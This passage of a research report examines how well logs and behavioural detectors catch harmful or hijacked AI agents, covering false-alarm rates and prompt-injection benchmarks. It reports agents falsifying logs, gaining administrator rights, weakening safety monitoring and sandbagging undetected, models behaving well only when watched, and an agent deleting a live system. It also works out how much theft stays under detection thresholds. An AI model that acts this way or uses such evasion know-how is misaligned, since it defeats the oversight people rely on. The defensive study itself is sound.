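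The 7% also applies to a selected group. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts because the agents had used the improvised message board, so the share among all the agents it launched may have been much lower. On the other hand, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts, and found that the model made errors in the analysis. Accidental gaps were far more common than the falsifications METR found. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had been reset. A monitor that treated every gap as tampering would therefore have raised many false alarms.

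### Why a signature is not enough

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies using agents make their logs tamper-evident. Linked digests like those in Sharif's proposal do this, but they don't help if the harness never recorded the action or recorded it wrongly. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, a chain of digests exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that a harness kept about itself. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

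Zhao also proves that an auditor can never confirm a claim such as "a person approved every email" from the agent's own log alone. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and records both. In a second case, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, but leaves the third out of the log. The two logs are identical, and their signatures are equally valid. An auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so one who accepts the claim in the first case would wrongly accept it in the second. The proof assumes that the agent, or the team running it, can omit actions from the log.

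An auditor can tell the two histories apart using a second record that the agent doesn't write. For emails, this could be the log of a mail gateway that another team runs and every message has to pass through. The auditor can compare the two logs to find emails the agent recorded but did not send and emails it sent but did not record. One unapproved email disproves the claim, as long as the record of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to account for every email.

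Approvals also need an independent record. In one of Zhao's invented cases, the agent's chat window logs a confirmation from a user, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a confirmation. The chat log entry shows only that somebody or something triggered an event under that user's account.

Matching the records does not always show who acted. In another of Zhao's examples, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. Either the agent or a person who shares the account may have sent the fourth. Separate accounts for agents and people would remove this doubt.

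The agent must also be unable to tamper with the second record. OpenAI reports that two of its agents independently gained administrator rights on the virtual machines containing their test environments. The agents might have been able to tamper with a recorder running inside those machines, even one that logged system calls. OpenAI is now adding sensors on the host computers and independent network monitoring.

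The bank's statement already gives the company a second record of the invoice agent's payments, which it can compare with the trace every day. The comparison would expose a payment that the harness failed to log or logged with the wrong account. It would not expose the dishonest clerk's invoices, because the agent made those payments and both records describe them correctly.

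## How accurate are behavioural detectors, and how many false alarms do they raise?

Even with a complete and accurate trace, a defender still has to decide whether the run was harmful. Some detectors learn an agent's usual workflow and flag departures from it. Others are classifiers trained on examples of harmless and attacked runs, or language models that read a run and judge it. Many designs combine these methods. Published scores are high, with recall often above 90%, but the tests contained far more attacks than a company is likely to find among its own agents.

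### Learning the usual workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that needs only the tool calls and responses passing through a gateway between an agent and its tools. One test agent helps patients choose a hospital department. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to find which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and gets a checklist from each.

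The software works out the order of the tools from past runs. The keywords come first, then triage, then the checklists, so the tools fall into three levels. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order because they are on the same level. The software splits such a run into two short units, each leading through triage to one department. A language model then summarises when each unit normally occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

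A new run can be abnormal in its structure or in its meaning. Its structure is abnormal if the run contains a unit the software has never seen, such as when the agent consults a department before triage. Its meaning is abnormal if the order is familiar but the conditions don't fit, such as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department. For the invoice agent, scheduling a payment before looking up the purchase order would be a structural anomaly. Making its usual five calls but paying an account that doesn't match the supplier's record would be a semantic one.

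Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the triage agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent, with equal numbers of structural and semantic anomalies. The scores depended on which language model wrote and checked the rules. With DeepSeek-V3, recall was 96.3% and precision 96.7% for the triage agent, and both were about 93% for the purchasing agent. Without the learned workflow, the same model caught 77.7% of the triage agent's abnormal runs and 75.7% of the purchasing agent's.

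For the purchasing agent, the detector caught all 150 structural anomalies but only 130 of the 150 semantic ones. With Gemma 3, the weakest model, it caught 64 of the semantic ones. Fraud is more likely to be semantic, since a false invoice can follow the normal procedure from start to finish.

The high precision depends on the mix of harmless and abnormal runs in the test. The published scores imply that Liu and colleagues tested each detector on about 300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. The detectors raised false alarms on about 10 of the triage agent's harmless runs and 21 of the purchasing agent's, giving false positive rates of 3.3% and 7%.

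Staff at a technology company also attacked a production agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. The detector caught 132 of the 140 runs in which they had disturbed the workflow, a recall of 94.3%, which Liu and colleagues call accuracy. They don't report how often the agent's ordinary work set off an alarm. The method never discards a learned relationship between tools, so an attack in the training runs would remain part of the permitted workflow.

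### Asking where each value came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses the origin of each argument as well as the order of the calls. For example, a payment is probably what the user wanted if the user typed the bank account into the request, but an outsider may have chosen an account that came from an email attachment. The agent reports the source of each value when it makes a call, and the software combines these reports into a provenance graph, a map of where the run's data came from.

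A classifier trained on earlier runs uses the graph to allow a call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, the software allows sensitive values that it already knows and that come from trusted sources, and a language model compares the rest with the user's request. On two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3% of successful prompt injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

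Because this check happens before the call, it can prevent a fraudulent payment instead of only reporting it. Its false alarms are also more disruptive. If the invoice agent handled 1,000 invoices a day, the system would interrupt about 49 legitimate runs. The provenance graph relies partly on the agent's own account of its sources. Sequeira and colleagues rightly don't fully trust this account, because a compromised agent could misstate where a value came from.

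### Training on harmless and attacked runs

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested which parts of a trace reveal an attack. One set of features contained only metadata: the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of its arguments and the length of its response. The other contained embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings) of the text of the arguments and responses. Zavrak compared three graph neural networks, which treat the calls in a session as linked points, with a simpler neural network and four older methods.

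The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks. The main score was the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Zavrak first divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and then kept the test tasks out of training altogether:

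| What the detector reads | AUROC, same tasks in training and test | AUROC, new tasks in test |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata detector had mostly learned which tools went with which tasks, which helped little on new tasks. Reading the text helped much more than choosing a better model. XGBoost, a fairly simple method that combines many decision trees, did best on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.975, a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%.

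Metadata is still useful for some purposes. Most attacks in RAS-Eval replaced an argument or falsified a response without changing which tools the agent used. But copying a customer database also changes the number of records retrieved, so Salesforce can look for data theft without reading prompts.

Keeping tasks out of training tests a detector on new tasks, but not on new kinds of attack. Results differed greatly between the kinds of attack in the dataset. In one test, a graph network caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, 82% of those that altered only responses, and 37% of those that altered only arguments. The last figure comes from just 57 sessions, but it is worrying for the invoice agent, because changing a bank account alters only an argument. On a second dataset, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the detector with the best AUROC (0.784)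 missed 39% of attacks and flagged 21% of harmless sessions.

Even the RAS-Eval scores may be too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but every attack targeted the same one, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak acknowledges that the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

### Asking a language model to judge the run

A language model can compare an action with the user's request without any training on past attacks. Meta's AlignmentCheck prompts a model with the request and a list of the agent's actions to check whether the newest action serves a different aim from the user's. The list omits the tools' responses, so instructions an attacker has hidden there never reach the model.

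Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector AlignmentCheck in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88% of compromised runs and 3.8% of harmless ones on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, a collection of artificial runs, it flagged 87% of attacked runs but also 31% of harmless ones. More than a quarter of AgentDrift's harmless test runs were "hard negatives", which resemble attacks.

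Reading every action with a language model is also expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a set of cheap rules, called a gate, that decides when to call the model:

| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
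| Gate and prompt tuned together | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

Tuning cut the cost by more than two thirds and halved the false alarms, but lowered recall by about nine points. The untuned gate's poor result shows how much performance depends on rules that somebody has to adapt to the agents being monitored. The runs came from an existing benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, so nobody had designed them to deceive this auditor.

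*TrajAD* (2026) describes a specially trained model that checks a run repeatedly as it unfolds and can halt it before the next step. Its tests covered procedural errors, not attacks, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the model would detect compromised agents.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

False positive rates of 3% to 7% sound low, but they would overwhelm a large company. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why. If *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

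precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *F* is tiny too. People tend to overlook *p* when they judge how likely an alarm is to be real, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting one event. A detector that caught both intrusions and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, so about two thirds of its alerts would be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alerts would be right. Axelsson cited research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false, but nobody had yet done such experiments in computer security.

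An agent platform can be much larger. Salesforce's handles about 1.8 million prompts a day. Suppose each prompt is a separate session, ten of the sessions are harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would catch nine harmful sessions and raise about 18,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 2,000 would be correct. Keeping false alarms to 30 a day, about the number of alerts Salesforce's team receives, would require a false positive rate of 1 in 60,000. If the 30 alerts had to include the nine correct ones, only 21 could be false, and the rate would have to be about 1 in 86,000.

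None of the detectors described above comes close:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms in 1.8 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned workflow, triage agent, Liu and colleagues | 96% | 3.3% | 60,000 |
| Provenance graph, Sequeira and colleagues | 94% | 4.9% | 88,000 |
| XGBoost reading text, Zavrak | 93% | 7.1% | 128,000 |
| Language model with tuned gate, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* | 73% | 5.9% | 106,000 |
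| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues | 88% | 3.8% | 68,000 |

The table can't show which detector is best, because each was tested on different runs. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms for most of them but lower recall, and the published results don't show what recall would remain at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 60,000.

The tests were too small to show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 60,000 anyway. A detector would have to process about 180,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm before a defender could be 95% confident that its rate was that low. Abbasi and colleagues reported one detector that flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 7,200 false alarms a day in the example. AgentSpy flagged none of 32 harmless runs, which is even weaker evidence.

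Harmful runs may be more common at some companies than ten in 1.8 million. Abbasi and colleagues calculated what would happen if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, which would be a very high rate. One of their classifiers, with a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would still raise 12 false alarms for every true one, a precision of 7.6%, on the mixture of harmless runs in AgentDrift. Its precision would rise to 11.7% if none of the harmless runs resembled attacks and fall to 3.9% if all of them did. Two companies could therefore use the same detector and face the same number of attacks but get very different precision, depending on how many of their harmless runs resemble attacks.

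The number of false alarms also depends on what the detector scores. If Salesforce scored each of its 12,000 agents once a day instead of scoring every session, it could keep false alarms to 30 a day with a false positive rate of 1 in 400, which seems much more attainable. But the average agent in the example has 150 sessions a day, and a single harmful one might barely change its daily totals. At a company with a few hundred sessions a day, a false positive rate of 1% gives staff only a few false alarms to check, though most alerts will still be false if attacks are rare.

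### Ordinary agents that set off rules for attackers

Evidence from real computers is scarcer. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, covers a week in June when the company's security software monitored coding agents on customers' Windows machines. Ordinary agents set off many of the software's rules describing how attackers behave.

In one case, Claude Code used a browser-control add-on that decrypted data the browser had stored, as password thieves do. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website. When the software blocked its first method, Codex tried several variations and then a different Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos' analysts had regarded this kind of persistence as a sign of a human attacker, because a simple script would have stopped.

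Among the rules that block an action, those against stealing credentials accounted for 56% of the alerts and those against running suspicious programs for 29%. Sophos counted each machine once per rule, however often an agent set off that rule. These percentages are shares of the alerts, not of all agent activity. Sophos doesn't say how many machines had an alert, how many ran coding agents or how many sessions were harmless, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from its figures. The only indication of scale is in Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which puts its customer base at more than 625,000 organisations. That number can't serve as a denominator because it is a count of organisations, not machines, and many of them may not use coding agents.

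Sophos sells the software that raised these alerts, so it has an interest in concluding that the rules were working as designed and that customers need policies for agents. Its claims are otherwise modest. It calls the data a first look, says the shift is not yet large, and admits that it couldn't confirm the purpose of one script an agent tried to install.

Some of these alarms may also have been justified. As far as Sophos could tell, no attacker was involved, but a company may still not want an agent to decrypt stored passwords. A baseline for each agent would have treated such behaviour as normal if the agent did it every day. Exempting coding agents from the rules would be riskier. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker inside a customer's network who was using a commercial coding assistant to run about a dozen agents that wrote and tested malware.

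The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) gives figures on alerts from the vendor Intezer. Alerts related to AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026; 94.1% of them were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. These figures cover companies' use of AI in general, so they don't measure the precision of any detector of agent behaviour, but they suggest that security teams already face about sixteen irrelevant AI alerts for each useful one.

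### Why test scores may not carry over

Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of promising research. They answered mainly that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike any it has seen. It must therefore assume that its training data cover all normal behaviour, which is the "closed world" of the title. They also argued that network traffic varies enormously, that errors have unusually serious consequences, that operators can't tell from an anomaly what has happened, and that researchers lack realistic data for testing.

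The objection about variety applies much less to agents with narrow jobs. The triage agent has a fixed workflow, so a few hundred runs can show most of what it does. Older evidence supports this. Axelsson compared published results with a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and found that statistical profiles of behaviour missed it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Detectors trained on the system calls of nine privileged Unix programs came close to it. However, an agent's model is less regular than those programs, and Sophos' coding agents have very broad jobs.

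The closed-world assumption is also easier to defend for a narrow agent, at least until its job or tools change. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from their classifiers to simulate new tools. When all the tools were unfamiliar, one classifier's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Training the second classifier with some tool names randomly hidden kept its rate between 5% and 7%, though it still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless runs. A company could instead retrain the detector whenever it adds a tool, which is manageable for an agent with ten tools.

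Axelsson reviewed tests for the US defence research agency DARPA in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. This isn't surprising, because those detectors used signatures of known attacks. A detector that learns a workflow only from normal runs doesn't depend on examples of attacks, but it still misses an attack that fits the workflow.

Knowing an agent's purpose also makes an anomaly easier to interpret. An analyst learns much more from an alert that an agent paid an account missing from the supplier's record than from one about an unusual pattern of network traffic. Narrow agents don't clearly reduce the harm from detection errors, and may increase it, because they can run many more sessions than people and each session can raise a false alarm.

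A narrow job doesn't solve the shortage of realistic tests either. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where their AUROCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so detection on AgentDojo was learnable.

The best detectors had learned patterns that came from how the researchers made the data. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of compromised runs and in no harmless ones, so a detector can succeed by finding the phrases. In AgentDrift, even the number "2026" helps separate the classes, because it appears in 74% of harmless training runs and 5% of attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, which judges actions against the user's request and was not trained on either dataset, still had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo.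 Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck's prompt, so that score may be somewhat inflated.

A company can avoid part of this problem by training a detector on its own agent's harmless runs. But it probably has few real attacks to test with, and any that its staff invent may contain their own giveaway phrases. It could at least measure the false positive rate properly by running the detector on several months of ordinary work. None of the evaluations in the table did this.

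### Attackers who know the detector

Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapted to the detector. That evaluation tested Praetor, which learns a map of an agent's permitted steps. The other ten include Zavrak's study and the evaluations of TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry and TrajAD.

Abbasi and colleagues didn't test adaptive attackers either, but they did change a single feature that an attacker can influence. One classifier's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and another's from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agent. The same change caused no such drop on AgentDojo, where it slightly raised the first classifier's recall, so the weakness may come partly from the artificial data.

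Real attackers adapt to detectors. An attacker that Sophos found in May 2026 had agents test malware against three security products, record every result and improve the next version. Axelsson expected something similar in 2000, reasoning that the makers of a commercial detector can't keep its signatures secret. An attacker who studies a detector can still use the unmodified attack if nothing else works better, so recall measured on a fixed set of attacks is probably the best a defender can expect.

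## Why can an agent be harder to catch than a person?

An intruder with a stolen password often stands out by signing in at three in the morning or from a country the account's owner has never visited, or by hurrying through folders looking for something worth taking. These signs are little help with the invoice agent, which works whenever invoices arrive, always runs on the same servers and finishes within seconds. If an attacker steers it through a poisoned attachment, nobody new signs in, and the agent's hours, location and speed stay the same.

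### Which clues still work

In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked three experts in cybersecurity and AI safety which signs would show that an agent was acting on its own. All three doubted that timing was a reliable sign. It might expose a crude agent, such as one that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. But an agent can follow any schedule, and one without a deadline might happen to space its steps much as a person would.

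Human attackers also leave traces outside the victim's network when they buy stolen passwords or share equipment with other criminals. One expert pointed out that an agent able to carry out a whole attack by itself would not leave these traces.

The experts had more confidence in what an agent produces. A human attacker has limited time and energy, so tends to do the minimum, whereas an agent may do far more than its aim requires. In the study's example, a person falsifying a financial record changes a few figures, while an agent might rewrite the database's entire history. An agent might also use the skill of a state intelligence service on a trivial target. Clues like these could make some agents easier to catch than people. But they rest on the judgement of three experts, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them on real cases. They are also little help in catching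 a compromised invoice agent that changes one bank account and does nothing else unusual.

### Harm inside an ordinary run

A fraudulent payment can use the invoice agent's usual five tool calls in their usual order and differ only in one argument, the account number. Yagubyan found that harmless runs vary more in their arguments than in the order of their tools. A baseline loose enough to allow this variation may also allow a harmful value, unless someone has written a specific check, such as comparing the account number with the supplier's record. This may be why one of Zavrak's detectors missed most of the attacks that altered only arguments.

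Many actions are also ambiguous. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from analysing malware (malicious software) to AI agents. A program that uploads files to a cloud folder may be stealing them or backing them up. Similarly, an agent that approves a transaction or changes a setting may be doing its job or causing harm, and the log entry is the same either way.

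An agent can also divide harmful work into pieces that each look normal, either over time or among several agents. A monitor that scores each agent separately may find nothing unusual in any one agent's share. The agents that METR studied on the July 2026 message board shared their work, though seldom to deceive people.

An agent can also work faster than a person, so it can do more before an alert arrives. Salesforce's alerts arrive 12 to 24 hours after the event. If the invoice agent takes a minute per invoice and works without stopping, it can process between 720 and 1,440 invoices in that time. A clerk who takes five minutes per invoice completes 96 in an eight-hour day. People may also stop checking the agent's work, in which case it doesn't have to evade anything. Practitioners told Bollinger and colleagues that staff review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful,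 and gradually lose track of what it has done.

### When an attacker shapes the behaviour

Evasion can come from an outside attacker or from the agent itself, and the evidence for the two is different.

The regularity that helps the defender also helps an attacker who compromises an agent. The invoice agent has one job and a few tools, so an outsider could guess much of its baseline without seeing it. In Huang, Mehmood and colleagues' model of attacks on an agent's memory, the attack begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies how the agent behaves. The model also includes a function for the attack's ability to avoid detection, which they define but don't measure.

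Attackers have long made malware resemble normal software, as Aonzo and colleagues recount. But a malware author decides exactly what the program does, while an attacker who steers an agent relies on a model that may refuse, make a mistake or add steps nobody asked for, and any of these could set off an alert. The attacker usually can't see the monitor's threshold either.

Few researchers have measured how these advantages and difficulties balance out, because evaluations of detectors rarely include attackers who adapt, as Abbasi and colleagues' audit showed. Results for fixed attacks, such as Zavrak's, don't show how much better an attacker who adapts would do.

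### When the agent hides its own conduct

To hide its conduct, an agent needs both the ability and the inclination. Most experiments test the ability by telling the agent to avoid detection.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes got past internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Astra also had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. However, the trade outlet Forkast reports that monitors reading only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. The decline in detectability therefore affects chain-of-thought monitoring more than the analysis of tool calls.

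METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested agents on a small set of tasks and found that more capable agents more often completed a hidden side task unnoticed. However, most agents behaved quite suspiciously, and the strongest monitors mainly missed single, subtle acts.

Capability alone does not determine how risky an agent is. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 400 simulated cases in which an agent pursued a harmful objective while trying to avoid a monitor. The monitor, GPT-4.1, read each run after it finished. A case counted as a failure of control only if the agent achieved the objective and the monitor missed it.

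The researchers also scored each model for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion on 29 separate tasks, then multiplied the three scores. Across the 13 models, this product had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. GPT-4.1 is older than most of the models it monitored, so a stronger monitor would probably have missed less. The failure rate also combines success at the harmful task with success at hiding it, so it doesn't measure evasion alone.

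There is less evidence that agents tend to hide without being instructed to. OpenAI says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model that had become better at hiding would also receive fewer flags, so the count alone can't show that Astra misbehaves less, though OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest that it does. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that the company can't yet explain why.

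### When the agent notices that it is being watched

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of this suspicion in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, looked for the same signs that a model suspected a test, using hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. The signs appeared in 19% of tasks that required a single reply and 6% of tasks in which the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of them came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. Suspicion may not be the cause of this difference, because some tasks may both look more artificial and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned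 that the evaluation might reward a refusal but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives better evidence of cause and effect. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that models took more covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, when the researchers removed awareness of being tested from the models' reasoning, and fewer when they added it.

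Noticing a monitor during real work is different from suspecting a test. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied the first case in *Training Natural Schemers*, using a model they had specially modified. They first trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to value helping as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as a means to that end, and to understand how oversight works. They then rewarded it for following company rules that conflicted with its users' interests. For instance, as a sales agent, it had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. A file in the agent's environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session.

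The researchers measured

oversight flip = (share of monitored sessions in which the model follows the rule) − (share of unmonitored sessions in which it does)

The flip is the difference between how often the model follows the rule in monitored and unmonitored sessions, so rates of 90% and 20% would give a flip of 70 percentage points. Across the three settings tested, the average flip was between 1 and 18 points before the reward training and between 43 and 95 points afterwards. Every rewarded session was monitored, so a model that obeyed only when watched earned exactly the same reward as one that always obeyed.

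This experiment shows that such behaviour can develop without being rewarded, but not that it is common. After the same reward training, a control model without the specially trained values showed no such difference in two of the three settings and only some difference in the third. The result replicated fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models tested.

If an agent obeys only when watched, a company that builds a baseline from monitored sessions would learn nothing about how the agent behaves in unmonitored ones. If the monitor covers every session and the agent knows it, the agent would always obey. The risk comes from gaps in coverage, where the agent changes its behaviour and the monitor has no record of it.

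### How far the comparison with malware goes

Malware analysts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run a suspicious program in an isolated environment to see what it does, but some programs check for signs of such an environment and behave harmlessly if they find them. Aonzo and colleagues conclude that anyone testing an agent should assume it may do the same. They recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the harness and reporting the worst result, treating an agent's attempts to examine its surroundings as a warning sign, and repeating the tests at unpredictable times after deployment.

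The comparison with malware is about the reliability of tests, not about motives. People write malware to do harm, whereas an agent may behave differently in a test because of its training, its instructions or its harness, whether or not it has any lasting goal of its own.

Agents are also harder to analyse than malware. An analyst who captures a malicious program can often study its code to find the condition that triggers the harm, then write a signature that protects everybody else. A model's weights contain no such readable condition, and the same model may behave differently the next time. But a company has far more power over its own agent than over an attacker's program, because it can take away the agent's tools, tighten its permissions or change the model.

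Warning signs are also less clear with an agent. An ordinary program has little reason to check whether it is running in an analyst's laboratory, but a coding agent has to examine its surroundings to do its job. A defender who treated every such check as suspicious would get many more false alarms like those in Sophos' data.

Comparisons with human attackers have similar limits. One investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that such comparisons were more restrictive than helpful, because investigators usually interpret an attacker's actions in terms of money, politics or fear of prison, and an escaped agent offers no such context. The lack of context is much less of a problem with an agent inside a company, which has a known task, known permissions and, ideally, a named owner.

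### Is "easier to evade" measured or only argued?

No published study appears to have compared how often people and agents can do the same harm unnoticed under the same monitor. The general claim that agents are harder to catch than people is therefore reasonable but apparently untested. Researchers have shown, more narrowly, that some agents can avoid some monitors when told to.

Schonlau and colleagues' masquerade experiment showed that people aren't easy to catch either. A security engineer interviewed for Bollinger and colleagues' study described years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that". When an agent has a narrow job, the defender at least has a clearer idea of what normal looks like, and the agent can do less while appearing normal.

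### How a threshold limits the harm

Suppose, as before, that an agent reads an average of 12 customer records per session with a standard deviation of 3, and that the monitor raises an alert above 21 records, which is three standard deviations over the average. An attacker who uses the agent to copy records can take at most about 9 extra per session on average without an alert, or 900 over 100 sessions. To take that many, the attacker must adjust the theft to each session's legitimate work, because a fixed 9 extra records would push roughly half of the sessions over the limit.

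The defender can reduce the total number of extra records by also checking the average of the 100 sessions. If the sessions are independent, that average has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a limit of three standard deviations is 0.9 records above normal. Over 100 sessions, that allows about 90 extra records instead of 900.

In general, if *σ* is the standard deviation, *k* the number of standard deviations allowed and *n* the number of sessions, then

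unnoticed total, checking each session = *nkσ*

unnoticed total, checking the average = *kσ*√*n*

The employee from the earlier example, who reads 40 records per session with a standard deviation of 30, has much more room:

| Extra records without an alert | Agent | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 9 | 90 |
| 100 sessions, each checked separately | 900 | 9,000 |
| 100 sessions, average also checked | 90 | 900 |

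The agent's narrower habits mean it can steal only a tenth as much per session as an employee can without being detected, but its speed can cancel this advantage. If the agent runs 1,000 sessions a day and the employee has one, the agent can steal up to 9,000 records a day undetected and the employee up to 90. Checking the agent's daily average lowers its limit to about 285.

These limits depend on the sessions being independent. If busy periods affect many sessions at once, and any two sessions have a correlation of 0.1 as a result, the standard deviation of the 100-session average rises from 0.3 to about 1. The total that can go unnoticed then rises from 90 records to about 300. The baseline must also stay fixed while the defender makes the comparison.

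An attacker who spreads a data theft over 100 agents, with one session each, leaves only a short history for each agent. The defender can still add up the sessions across agents, by the user who requested them, or by where the data went, but only if the logs connect the sessions and someone has thought to group them that way.

The calculation doesn't help when one small act does all the damage. A single record may contain the password to the whole database, and a single payment of €4,900 to the wrong account is below the invoice agent's limit. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine repair task and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which took the service down for 13 hours. An average over 100 sessions would have been useless because a single decision caused the harm.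 Requiring a person's approval before any deletion could have prevented it.

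## What can a monitor of behaviour detect, and what can it not?

A monitor misses some harm even when neither an attacker nor the agent is trying to hide it. The invoice agent may overlook an invoice, or a clerk may use an agent to export customer records and then sell them. In both cases, the trace can be complete and accurate without showing that anything is wrong.

### Safety and liveness properties

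A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "never pay the same invoice twice". A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "pay every approved invoice". Both terms have narrower meanings here than in everyday use, and breaking a liveness property can do just as much damage as breaking a safety property.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the difference by what an observer can learn from a run. An agent breaks a safety property at a definite step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. The good thing that a liveness property requires can still happen, however long the observer has waited. Every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Pay every approved invoice exactly once" combines the two rules above.

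A monitor can therefore confirm a second payment as soon as it happens, but while the agent is still running, the monitor can't rule out that a missing payment will come later. A deadline removes this difficulty. "Pay every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because an invoice that is still unpaid on day 31 permanently violates it.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

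Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run of a program and can intervene only by stopping it. The monitor has to base its verdict on that run alone. It can't see the future, so it has to stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have put things right. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce only safety properties.

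In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and stop the program if it then tries to send a message. In another example, a customer has paid a seller. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply do nothing.

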